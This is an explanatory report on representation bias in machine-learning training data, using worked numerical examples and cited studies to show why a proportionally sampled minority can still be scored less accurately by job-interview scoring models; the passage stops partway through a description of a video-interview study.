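# Representation bias in training data: why a proportionally represented group can still be scored less accurately

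## What it means for a group to be represented in training data

A dataset has representation bias when it contains too few members of some group for a machine-learning model trained on it to do well on them. The model works out its rules from past cases, so it may do worse on kinds of people who seldom appear in them. Researchers have described the problem in medical records, photographs, student writing and hiring.

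Poor data collection is the familiar cause of underrepresentation. A group that makes up a tenth of the population may supply only a fiftieth of the data, and better sampling would correct this. But a group can also be small in the data because it is a small part of the population. Even if the dataset matches the population exactly, a model may still score the minority less accurately than the majority. Employers increasingly use machine learning models to assess job applicants, sometimes from recorded video interviews. Tay, Woo and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias* that biased interview scores could keep minority applicants out of a job or a whole occupation.

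### How a scoring model learns

Developers of an interview-scoring model start with interviews that people have already watched and rated, say from 1 to 5. Software turns each recording into numbers, known as features: how often the applicant used certain words, how long the pauses lasted, how often the applicant smiled. A training procedure then searches for a formula that gets from the features to the ratings. The simplest is a weighted sum:

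predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Each x is a feature and each b is a weight. The procedure adjusts the weights until the predictions are as close as possible to the human ratings, on average, across everyone in the data. Neural networks and other elaborate methods replace the sum with a more flexible function, but they are also fitted to keep the average error small. A single formula fitted to all groups together is called a pooled model.

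The ratings are called ground truth, a term that can overstate their accuracy. Tay and colleagues describe ground truth as the data that researchers give a model to predict, with all the usual problems of reliability and validity. Because the ratings are fallible, so are the predictions of a model trained on them. When the ratings are systematically wrong, and more so for one group than for another, the data has label bias.

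Developers check the formula on cases they held back from training. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates the usual split with 1,000 loan records, using 600 for training, 100 for choosing among versions of the model, and 300 for the final test. Accuracy is how closely predictions match the ground truth in the final test set. For scores on a scale, researchers often measure it by a correlation or by the average size of the error.

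### Share and count

Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the people a model will score, and the developers have data on 1,000 past applicants. The group can be represented in that data in several ways.

| State of the group | Share of the data | Members in a sample of 1,000 | Members in a sample of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-represented | 1% | 10 | 200 |
| Proportional | 5% | 50 | 1,000 |
| Balanced | 50% | 500 | 10,000 |

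A group is under-represented when its share of the data is smaller than its share of the population. In a proportional sample, the two shares match. A balanced sample deliberately includes equal numbers from each group, regardless of their shares of the population.

A group with a smaller share can have more members if the sample is larger. The under-represented group in the larger sample has 200 members, four times as many as the proportional group in the smaller one. Splitting the data also leaves fewer members for each purpose. If the developers divide their 1,000 applicants into sets of 600, 100 and 300, and keep the shares constant, the 50 minority applicants become 30 for training, 5 for choosing a version and 15 for the final test. A test on 15 people gives only a rough estimate of how accurately the model scores the group.

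*Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a survey of ways to find and repair shortages of data about particular groups, describes a measure of relative group size and a measure of absolute count. The first, the representation rate, is the size of the smallest group divided by that of the largest. With a threshold of 0.8, a dataset of 1,000 men and women needs at least 445 of each. The second, data coverage, depends only on the number of examples from each group, so a dataset of 900 men and 100 women passes if the threshold is 100.

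The proportional sample of 1,000 has a representation rate of 50/950, or about 0.05. Collecting more data in the same proportions will raise coverage but not this rate. The survey cites a rule of thumb that each minority subgroup needs at least 20 to 50 examples, which the 50 applicants would just satisfy. Meeting it is weak assurance, because the rule comes from general statistics, and Shahbazi and colleagues say that the right threshold depends on the application. An interview model may weigh thousands of word counts and vocal features, often more than there are people in the training data, and 50 people are too few to determine most of those weights reliably.

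### When a small group counts as a biased sample

Faultless sampling can still leave a group badly served. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an early version of the pair's framework, replaces the loose phrase "biased data" with separate names for separate sources of harm. It uses P for the true distribution of cases and P̂ for the distribution in the training data. If the two differ, the data has selection bias in the ordinary statistical sense. Representation bias occurs when P̂ supplies too few examples from some part of the range of cases, which leaves the model more uncertain there. This can happen even when P̂ matches P exactly. For example, a group that makes up 5% of both distributions will probably get a less robust model.

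The final version, from 2021, drops this notation and defines representation bias less neatly, as occurring when the sample "under-represents some part of the population" and the model then generalises badly for some of the people it is used on. Only two of the three causes Suresh and Guttag list involve a mismatch between sample and population, although the definition alone suggests a sampling error. Developers may sample the wrong population, as when a model built on data from Boston is used in Indianapolis, or they may reach only part of the right one. The third cause requires no mismatch. For example, perhaps 5% of the people in a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40 are pregnant. Even if the sampling is perfect and the model is used on that same population, it "will likely be less robust" for pregnant people, because it has less data about them to learn from.

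So the 2019 remark still holds in substance, though "under-represents" has to be read broadly enough to include a group that is merely scarce. The 5% figure is illustrative, no experiment accompanies it, and "likely" allows for exceptions. Shahbazi and colleagues repeat the example almost unchanged, again without a measurement, but they also describe a small experiment in which models had to decide whether a point in a picture lay inside the outline of a cat. When the experimenters removed the training points around one ear, the models wrongly assigned 54% of the ear's points to the background, against an overall error rate below 5%. When they instead emptied a patch far from the outline, performance there differed from the rest of the picture by only about 4%. How many examples are too few therefore depends on what the model has to learn from them.

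*The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2024) defines representation bias differently, as a difference between the distribution of the training samples and the true distribution. By that definition, a proportionally represented group cannot suffer from representation bias, however badly the model serves its members. The paper's example, which Suresh and Guttag also use, is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, of which about 45% come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. This example doesn't show how the two definitions differ, because a collection meant to represent all natural images, with so few from two such populous countries, is biased under both.

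Recent papers still define representation bias differently. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) applies the term to datasets that lack sufficient information about a subgroup, which is close to Suresh and Guttag's meaning. *The Gold in Bias* (Kheya et al., 2026) treats imbalance as enough for representation bias to arise, so even a perfectly proportional sample would be suspect whenever its groups differ in size. That definition would decide in advance whether such a sample is biased, which ought to be an empirical question. This report therefore uses "representation bias" in Suresh and Guttag's sense of too few examples for the model to do well, and "selection bias" for any mismatch with the population.

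### Two engineers and the same remedy

Collecting more data on a group improves a model's results for that group in some cases but not others. Suresh and Guttag open their 2019 paper with an invented example of each. In the first, an engineer finds that her system for detecting smiles in photographs misses more smiles on women than on men. She adds images of women until the dataset has equal numbers of both, and the system improves for women. In the second, her colleague trains a model on job candidates rated by human assessors, and it rates far fewer women than men as suitable. He also adds data on many more women, but the model's behavior doesn't change.

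The smile detector lacked examples, whereas the hiring model's problem was that it used an assessor's opinion as ground truth in place of actual qualification. If assessors mark women half a point below equally qualified men, then adding 500 women adds 500 ratings that are half a point too low, and the model learns the deduction more reliably. The 2021 version replaces the smile detector with a heart attack detector and makes the colleague a recruiter of laboratory technicians, but the outcome is the same. Later in that version, Suresh and Guttag explain more formally that collecting data on more people changes how cases enter the sample but not how a person's qualifications become a recorded rating.

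Women are about half of most populations, so when the engineer evened up her images of women and men, she made her sample both roughly proportional and balanced. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, making the sample proportional and making it balanced would be different tasks, and the story doesn't show which would have helped.

### Accuracy, scores and selection

The hiring model in the story might reproduce the ratings it was trained on equally closely for men and women and still treat women unfairly. It therefore helps to separate several comparisons that discussions of "bias" often conflate.

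The accuracy gap is the difference between groups in how closely the model's scores match the ground truth. In the invented figures below, human raters gave the same four ratings to the applicants in each group.

| Human rating | Model's score, group A | Model's score, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The model's scores are off by 0.2 points for everyone in group A and by 1 point for everyone in group B, an accuracy gap of 0.8 points. Both groups still average 3.0 because the errors in group B cancel out. If the employer invites everyone the model scores above 3.5, one in four applicants from each group gets an invitation. In group B, that invitation goes to an applicant the raters gave a 3 instead of the one they gave a 4.

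The score gap is the difference between groups in average model score. If men average 3.4 and women 3.1, the gap is 0.3 points, but the gap alone is not enough to tell whether the model has erred. If the raters' averages were also 3.4 and 3.1, the model has reproduced a difference already present in the ratings, which may be genuine or a result of label bias. If the raters gave both groups an average of 3.3, the model has introduced the difference.

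Employers and courts more often compare selection rates. The adverse impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by another's. If 190 of 950 majority applicants and 7 of 50 minority applicants advance after an interview, the rates are 20% and 14%, and the ratio is 0.70. In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Because the minority group has only 50 applicants, one more success would raise the ratio to exactly 0.80 and remove the warning.

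The 0.8 benchmark comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, whose official standing is in doubt. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job-discrimination law, plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November, and by October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would still face liability for practices that disproportionately harm a protected group.

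Tay and colleagues, who approach the subject from psychological testing, use the term "machine-learning measurement bias" when a trained model functions differently for different subgroups. The model can predict different scores for people from different subgroups who have the same ground-truth score, or predict more accurately for one group than for another. A difference in scores between groups is not in itself measurement bias. For instance, women on average report more extraversion than men, and a model that reproduces this difference is measuring correctly. Hiring based on those scores may still produce adverse impact, but the question is then whether extraversion should be a hiring criterion.

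Any such test has two limitations. If one group's ratings vary less, the correlation between predictions and ratings will tend to be lower for that group even when the typical error is no larger, so an accuracy gap measured by correlation may partly reflect the spread of the ratings. Both signs of measurement bias are also measured against the ground-truth ratings, so a model that faithfully reproduces biased ratings will show neither. This is a good reason to follow Tay and colleagues' advice to examine the ratings before the model.

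### Which population a hiring sample should mirror

A sample is proportional only relative to some population, and in hiring it is hard to say which population to use. Tay and colleagues list four options: the organisation's current workforce, the local community, the nation, and the qualified applicants, whose makeup the employer may not know. The choice can determine whether a group counts as under-represented or over-represented. If a minority forms 5% of the nation, 12% of the city and 2% of the firm's staff, a sample with 50 members of that group among 1,000 people is proportional to the nation, but under-represents the group relative to the city and over-represents it relative to the firm.

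Throughout, "proportional" means in proportion to the population the model will score, since that is the relevant population for judging its accuracy. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on skin-cancer detection, finds at least three senses of "representative" in use across the sciences: a sample may mirror the frequencies in the population, cover every relevant subgroup adequately (by deliberate oversampling if necessary), or suit the question at hand. An employer who reports "representative" training data could mean any of these.

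People disagree about which population training data should represent because they have different aims. Tay and colleagues distinguish realized representativeness, which reflects the current proportions of groups, from desired representativeness, which reflects the proportions someone thinks there should be. They illustrate the risk of realized representativeness with Amazon's résumé-screening tool, which learned from the company's existing programmers, mainly men, and favoured men. The example is imperfect because a workforce also reflects earlier hiring decisions, and the case cannot separate their effect from that of a simple shortage of women. Desired representativeness is also difficult because someone must decide, for example, what the ideal percentage of Asian people in computer science would be.

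Tay and colleagues lean towards a third option, a sample in which the groups are equal in number and have the same distribution of ground-truth scores. They worry that if one group has lower ratings in a representative sample, the model may learn to predict ratings from proxies, which are inputs from which group membership can be inferred. But they present this option as a suggestion, and say that nobody yet knows whether training on a representative sample is better for reducing measurement bias.

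## Why a proportional sample can leave an accuracy gap

A minority group can be scored less accurately even when every group's share of the training data matches its share of the population. The model may use a single formula for groups that need different ones. The minority may have too few members in the data for training to produce reliable weights. Its recordings or ratings may contain more random error, or the raters may have consistently marked its members too low or too high. Collecting more data in the same proportions removes only the gap caused by small numbers.

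Squared error makes these causes easy to separate. An applicant to whom the raters gave a 3 and the model a 2.5 contributes 0.25 to it. If p₁ is the first group's share of the training data and R₁ its average squared error, and so on for the other groups, then training a pooled model means minimising

p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + …

In a proportional sample, this sum is also the average error over everyone the model will score, so a group that makes up 5% of applicants gets 5% of the weight.

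### One formula for two groups

In an invented example, a single input x, such as the amount of detail in an applicant's answers, has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. For the majority, 90% of applicants, the human rating rises by 1 point for each unit of x. For the other 10%, it rises by only 0.2 points, perhaps because detail is a weaker sign of skill among them.

The pooled model multiplies x by one slope, b. Even a group's own best slope would leave some error, because x doesn't fully determine the rating. The excess error is what the pooled slope adds to that, which is (b − 1)² for the majority and (b − 0.2)² for the minority. Training therefore minimises

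0.9(b − 1)² + 0.1(b − 0.2)²

and the minimum lies at b = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

| Training mix | Pooled slope | Excess error, majority | Excess error, minority | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (90/10) | 0.92 | 0.0064 | 0.5184 | 0.0576 |
| Balanced (50/50) | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With the proportional sample, the minority's excess error is 81 times the majority's. This gap doesn't depend on sample size, so it would be the same with a million applicants as with a thousand. Balancing the sample closes the gap, but it multiplies the majority's excess error by 25 and nearly triples the average excess error over the population. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on what the employer values.

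Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analyse this situation, a single linear model that has to serve two groups. They express the choice as a weight, λ, on one group's error. For a group that forms 90% of the population, λ = 0.9 minimises the average error, while λ = 0.5 gives both groups equal importance. With one input, their formula for the best slope is

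b = [λv₁b₁ + (1 − λ)v₂b₂] / [λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂]

where b₁ and b₂ are the groups' own slopes and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of x within each group. The variances matter because the same mistake in the slope costs more in a group whose members differ more on x. Suppose x has a variance of 4 among minority applicants and still 1 among the majority. Equal weights then give a slope of 0.36, with an excess error of 0.41 for the majority and 0.10 for the minority. The balanced sample has reversed the gap instead of closing it.

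Fallah and colleagues also distinguish a group's weight from its share of the sample. The weight is how much errors in that group count, and the number of members in the sample determines how much the developers know about the group. Developers can oversample a minority to learn more about it and still weight its errors by its population share.

Giving each group its own slope would remove the gap in the example. But Fallah and colleagues note that hiring systems typically apply one model to all applicants because Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act discourages group-specific models.

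Suresh and Guttag call this problem aggregation bias and distinguish it from representation bias. It arises when developers use one model for groups in which the same inputs go with different outcomes. Their example is HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose diabetes. HbA1c levels differ in complex ways across ethnicities and genders, so a single model that predicts complications is unlikely to be the best one for any group, even if all groups are equally represented. They say such a model may be optimal for no group or may fit the dominant group, and the two rows of the table above show one case of each. Tay and colleagues list the same mismatch between features and ground truth as a source of measurement bias in psychological assessment.

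### When the inputs reveal the group

Leaving group membership out of the inputs doesn't always force a model to treat everyone alike, because other inputs may act as proxies. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025), a paper on statistical methods for explaining differences between groups, gives the formula for the best pooled prediction:

m(x) = e(x)μ₁(x) + [1 − e(x)]μ₀(x)

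Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the best predictions for each group separately, and e(x) is the probability that a person with inputs x belongs to group 1. If the inputs identify everyone's group, e(x) is 0 or 1, so each person gets their own group's prediction. If the inputs carry no information about the group, e(x) is group 1's share of the population, as in the example with one slope.

Most proxies only partly indicate group membership. Suppose that 80% of minority applicants and 5% of majority applicants share a feature of speech that is unrelated to x within each group. Minority members then make up 64% of the applicants with the feature, so the best slope for these applicants is 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.49. They make up only 2.3% of the applicants without it, for whom the best slope is 0.98. A model that uses both slopes cuts the minority's excess error from 0.52 to 0.19 and raises the majority's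 from 0.006 to 0.013.

A plain weighted sum can't give people with the speech feature a different slope on x. Adding the feature to the sum only shifts their scores by a fixed amount. A different slope requires a term that combines the two inputs. Decision trees and neural networks can find such combinations without a developer specifying them.

A good overall fit is poor evidence that a pooled model fits each group well. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* includes a constructed example in which the true relation is strongly curved in both groups, but the mixture of the two curves is a straight line. A linear regression on the pooled data matches the mixture perfectly but is wrong for both groups.

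### Too few people to settle the weights

A model that learns a separate relation for the minority has to learn it from the minority's own data, which may be scarce. For ordinary least squares, the standard method of choosing weights that minimise squared error, Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, shows that estimating the weights adds an excess error of roughly

σ²d/n

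where d is the number of inputs, n is the number of people, and σ² is the noise variance, meaning the variation in ratings that the inputs can't explain. Suppose developers fit separate formulas with 20 inputs to 950 majority and 50 minority applicants, and the noise variance is 1 in both groups.

| Sample | Majority members | Minority members | Excess error, majority | Excess error, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
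| 1,000, proportional | 950 | 50 | 0.021 | 0.400 |
| 10,000, proportional | 9,500 | 500 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| 1,000, balanced | 500 | 500 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

Ten times as much data in the same proportions shrinks the gap from 0.38 to 0.04, although the minority's share is still 5%. Balancing the sample of 1,000 instead closes the gap and leaves the average error over the population at 0.04. A sample of 1,000 with about 190 minority members would lower that average to 0.029.

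The approximation understates the error for small groups. When the inputs follow a normal distribution, the exact value is σ²d/(n − d − 1), which gives 0.69 for the 50 minority applicants instead of 0.40. With 40 inputs, the error is 4.4 times the noise variance for the minority and 0.044 times for the majority. When there are more inputs than people, ordinary least squares no longer has a unique solution, and developers of interview models have to use methods that constrain the weights.

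Pooling the two groups' data avoids much of this error. If both groups had the same relation between inputs and ratings, one formula fitted to all 1,000 applicants would have an excess error of about 0.02 for everybody, and the minority's small size would not make its scores less accurate. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) reports that in preliminary tests, using a separate model for each group raised the error rates of both groups, because neither model could learn from the other group's data.

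Whether a pooled or separate formula is more accurate for the minority depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and let D be the sum of the squared differences between the two groups' weights. The pooled formula then adds about 0.95² × D to the minority's error, plus 0.02 for estimation. This is less than the 0.40 from a separate formula as long as D is below about 0.42. With 10,000 applicants, the threshold falls to about 0.04. More data can't fix a formula that is too simple to fit both groups, but it can make a more complex formula accurate enough to be the better choice.

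Chance in sampling also affects any measured gap. In the example with one input, suppose the applicants who happen to be sampled give a pooled slope of 0.90 instead of 0.92. The average excess error barely changes, from 0.0576 to 0.0580, but the minority's excess error falls by 0.028 and the majority's rises by 0.004. Fallah and colleagues prove that, in linear models generally, a small error in the shared formula has only a second-order effect on the average error but usually a first-order effect on each group's error, which may help one group and harm the other.

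They also derive how many people to sample from each group when one linear model serves both. If the groups have the same noise and the same variation in inputs, and the developers already know that variation, the sample sizes should be proportional to the weights on the groups' errors. An employer who weights every applicant equally should then take a proportional sample. If the developers also have to estimate the variation in inputs, and the groups' slopes are far apart, more equal sample sizes become preferable.

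In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) first used coloured digits to test how far a group needs examples of its own. They trained a neural network to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd, then retrained its last layer on samples of a fixed size in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. Accuracy on red or green digits was roughly the same whatever their share. Accuracy on digits under 5 dropped sharply as these became scarce, and so did accuracy on digits over 5 when those were scarce. The network has to recognise the digit to do the task, but it can ignore the colour.

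Their explanation is that a group's share matters to the extent that the network represents its members differently from other people with the same label. They prove part of this. If ε is the largest distance between the groups' representations for any label, on a scale from 0 to 1, changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. In real images and text, changing the mix had effects ranging from none to a loss of almost 10% in accuracy on skin images from a source missing from the training data. Most of these tests retrained only the last layer, which limits the effect of any change in the mix. When the experimenters trained whole networks from scratch, a group's share had up to ten times as much effect on the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

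### Noisier ratings and recordings

Developers can have plenty of minority applicants and a suitable formula, and still find a gap because the group's data contains more random error. For ratings, psychologists measure this by reliability, the share of the variance in ratings that reflects real differences between applicants. The standard correction formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

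If a model's scores correlate at 0.6 with applicants' real quality, they will correlate at 0.49 with ratings that have a reliability of 0.67 and at 0.42 with ratings that have a reliability of 0.50. If the majority's ratings are the more reliable ones, the developers will measure an accuracy gap of 0.07, even though the model predicts real quality equally well in both groups.

Adding more raters will change these numbers, unlike adding more applicants. If one rater has a reliability of 0.50, the average of two equally reliable raters who err independently has a reliability of 0.67. The average of four has a reliability of 0.80, which would raise the observed correlation to 0.54.

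The drop in correlation for a group whose members differ less from one another, mentioned earlier, is known as range restriction. An employer might cause it by interviewing only the minority applicants who have passed a stricter first screening. If r is the correlation in the full range and u is the group's spread as a fraction of the full spread, the restricted correlation is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

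If the correlation is 0.6 at the usual spread of the model's scores, halving that spread lowers it to 0.35, although the typical error stays the same size.

In a linear model, random noise in a feature shrinks its slope towards zero, in proportion to the feature's reliability, even with enough data. Suresh and Guttag write that if measurement only adds random noise to features or labels, the model's parameters will converge, given enough data, to those that correct measurements would have given. In a linear model, this is true only of noise in the labels.

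For example, suppose the true slope is 1 in both groups, but the recorded input has a reliability of 0.8 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority. The best slopes on the recorded input are then 0.8 and 0.5, so the groups appear to need different formulas even though the underlying relation is the same. In a sample that is 90% majority, the pooled slope is about 0.75, and the squared error is 0.43 higher for the minority. Giving each group its own best slope would remove 0.13 of this gap. The remaining 0.30 would persist with any amount of data because the recorded input contains less information about the minority. Other slopes could narrow it only by making the majority's scores less accurate. Speech recognition that garbles one group's answers more often could have this effect.

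Credit scoring offers evidence that such differences in noise can be large. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) presents an economic model of US consumer lending in which the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores is about twice as high for minority consumers as for others. The paper attributes roughly half of the estimated disparities in credit access and credit misallocation to this difference. It traces the noise mainly to the underlying credit reports, so a better scoring algorithm might do little to reduce it.

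Developers can easily mistake the effects of poor measurement for a task that is inherently harder in one group. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives breast density as a possible source of real difficulty, since it differs between groups of women and may complicate diagnosis. The paper also describes work on chest X-rays that challenges anatomical explanations for accuracy gaps between men and women and points instead to label errors, recording quality and other peculiarities of the datasets.

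### Ratings that are wrong in one direction

Random errors in ratings tend to cancel out over many applicants, but label bias doesn't. Suppose the groups are equally qualified, and raters mark minority applicants, who make up 10% of the total, half a point too low. The next table gives the average error of three otherwise accurate models, measured first against the ratings and then against actual qualifications. A minus sign means the scores are too low.

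| Model | Against ratings: majority | Against ratings: minority | Against qualifications: majority | Against qualifications: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proxies, proportional sample | −0.05 | +0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| No proxies, balanced sample | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Inputs reveal the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

The model whose inputs reveal the group looks perfect when developers check it against the ratings, but it is the only one of the three that scores equally qualified applicants differently by group. The top-row model without proxies is nearly right for everyone, but in the same check it appears to score the minority almost half a point too high. If developers mistook this for a real accuracy gap and added inputs to close it, the model would learn the raters' deduction.

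The correlation within each group doesn't help here, because subtracting half a point from everyone in a group doesn't change that correlation. Developers need a measure of qualification from another source, such as later job performance, to fill in the last two columns, and that measure may also be biased.

Label bias can also arise without anyone giving a wrong rating. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) examines medical data in which doctors test some groups of patients less often than others, so illnesses in those groups may go unrecorded. In its theory and simulations, unequal testing caused no performance gap when the groups had identical distributions of risk. When the distributions differed, which the paper describes as more likely in health care, gaps appeared under certain patterns of undertesting.

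### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues offer a way to tell most of these causes apart. They imagine training the same kind of model many times on different random samples, and split each group's expected error into three terms. Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available inputs would leave. Bias is the extra error from the gap between that best prediction and the model's typical prediction across the samples. Variance is the error that comes from predictions changing from one sample to the next. With N, B and V for the three terms, the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

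|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

"Bias" here has its technical statistical sense and implies nothing about prejudice.

| Cause of the gap | Term | More data, same mix | Balanced mix | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One formula for different groups | Bias | No effect | Moves error between groups | A formula that can differ by group |
| Small counts | Variance | Shrinks the gap | Shrinks the gap | More members of the small group |
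| Noisier inputs or ratings | Noise | No effect | No effect | Better recordings, more inputs, more raters |
| Label bias | None | No effect | No effect | Different or corrected ratings |

The decomposition has no term for label bias because it measures all errors against the recorded outcome, and Chen and colleagues place such bias outside the scope of their work.

These differences can be positive or negative, so they can also cancel. If the majority's ratings are noisier and the minority has few examples, the two groups may have equal errors in a small sample, and a gap will open as more data reduces the minority's variance. For yes-or-no predictions, variance can reduce a group's error, because random variation sometimes corrects a typical prediction that is wrong. Chen and colleagues also prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap without either additional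 information or extra bias or variance. In practice, adding bias or variance often means making predictions worse for the group with less noise.

Chen and colleagues' 2018 experiments show how much the balance of causes can vary. They first used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from US census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Gender was not an input. The model missed 45% of the women who earned that much and 39% of the men who did. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people shrank the gap between women's and men's miss rates by 40%. By fitting a curve to the results, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points.

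Overall, the model made more errors on men, and three methods of estimating noise all produced higher figures for men. But one method put the noise for men between 0.001 and 0.040, and another put it between 0.10 and 0.19, so at least one of these ranges must be wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that noise is hard to estimate when there are many inputs.

The second experiment predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital. The developers trained and tested the model on patients from the same pool, of whom 71% were white, 9% Black and 3% Hispanic. Predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, so a group with a small share of the data doesn't necessarily have a high error rate. Their error rate was much lower than that of Black patients, although about one in ten died in both groups. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from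 0.12 to 0.30 across ethnic groups.

In the third experiment, which predicted book ratings from review text, the squared error was 0.36 for female authors and 0.22 for male authors. Chen and colleagues suggest, based on extrapolation, that targeted sampling of the less represented gender could eliminate this gap, but they did not collect the extra reviews.

### Reweighting the data a developer already has

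Developers who can't recruit more minority applicants often reweight the data, multiplying each person's error during training by a weight that is usually larger for smaller groups. If they give the minority in the 90/10 example a weight of 9, the pooled slope moves from 0.92 to 0.60, the same as in a balanced sample. But the sample has no more minority applicants than before, so reweighting adds no information about them. With 950 majority and 50 minority applicants, giving the groups equal total weight makes each minority applicant count 19 times as much as a majority applicant, which also magnifies the effect of anything unusual in that applicant's rating.

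Partial reweighting may be better than full correction. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) show that when group shares in the training data differ from those in the population, weights that fully correct the shares are unbiased only as the sample grows without limit. In a finite sample, weights between the existing mix and the target mix give lower error.

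Reweighting may have almost no effect on large neural networks. A network with enough parameters can fit every training case exactly, so every training error is zero and stays zero whatever weight it is given. The same fit then minimises both the weighted and unweighted sums of errors. The network's scores for new applicants depend on how it interpolates between the training cases, and weighting errors that are already zero can't change that.

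Networks that sort cases into categories usually train with cross-entropy, a loss that approaches zero without reaching it, but the result is similar. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced networks early in training but that this effect faded if the network could separate the training cases. Penalties on large parameters restored some of the effect. Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the fading effect to the loss function rather than the size of the network. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as a network becomes more confident, and they showed that losses that fall more slowly make the weights effective again.

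Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly clarified when weights still work. Much of it studies rare categories that a model must predict, such as an uncommon digit, and applies to demographic groups by analogy. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) confirms that the effect of weighting fades during training, but finds that penalising large parameters did not restore it when categories were unequal in size.

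Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ordinary training, the network distinguished the common digits from each other by step 40, but did not distinguish the rare ones until step 183. With reweighting, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model of such a network, both kinds of training end at the same solution, so reweighting changes only the order of learning and a developer benefits from it only by stopping early.

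Another option is to keep most of a trained network and refit only its last layer, which is a weighted sum with far fewer parameters. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) shows that weighting the smaller category more heavily does work here, but that the usual weights are too small. For a category with 20% of the cases, the usual weight is 80/20 = 4. If the last layer has a fifth as many inputs as there are training cases, the paper's formula gives 7. The derivation assumes normally distributed data and squared error, but heavier weights also did better in tests on photographs when data was scarce. Once the ratio of inputs to cases exceeds twice the small category's share, no weight can equalise the errors. With 1,000 cases and a category that makes up 5% of them, the limit is 100 inputs.

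According to *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025), discarding majority cases until the groups are equal works even in very large networks because it changes which cases the network has to fit. But in a sample of 950 and 50, this would discard 900 of the 1,000 applicants. Stromberg and colleagues found that when the last layer is small enough for weights to work, the right weights gave lower errors than discarding data.

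Reweighting demographic groups has had mixed results. *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization* (2026) applies it to a network that sends each case to specialised sub-networks, and reports that reweighting cut a measure of the difference in error rates between groups from 13.3 to 4.2. Deep networks can therefore respond strongly to weights in some settings. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) compares six types of classifier and finds that reweighting consistently brought the groups closer together, but made the models miss more cases in whichever group had the predicted outcome more often. The share of that group's cases that the models missed rose by 2.0 percentage points when the group was the majority and by 6.1 points when it was a minority of 20%.

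## Video interviews scored after training on equal numbers of men and women

Equal numbers of men and women in the training data don't guarantee equally accurate scores. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, trained models on mock job interviews with 262 men and 262 women. The two groups had nearly identical average ratings, but the models' scores matched the ratings more closely for women. Tay and colleagues suggested this kind of sample, and Tay and Woo worked on both papers.

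### Matching men and women

The interviews came from 733 people, mostly undergraduates in the later years of their degree. Each recorded answers to six questions for an imaginary managerial job. At least three trained research assistants, and usually four, watched each interview and rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that they would recommend hiring the person and that the person would perform well in the job. The average of these ratings, called hireability, was the ground truth.

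Hireability had a reliability of 0.67, which Booth and colleagues describe as moderate. It correlated only 0.15 with a test of general mental ability and 0.22 with a test of verbal ability. It is safer to treat hireability as the raters' opinion of an interview than as a measure of how well someone would do the job.

Of the participants, 465 were women, 262 were men and six were non-binary, which was too few to analyse. A matching algorithm kept all the men and picked 262 of the women so that the groups' average hireability ratings differed by no more than a twentieth of a standard deviation. The actual difference was 0.03 points, and the two sets of ratings did not differ significantly in spread or shape. So the accuracy gap can't come from a shortage of either gender, and range restriction in the ratings is an unlikely cause.

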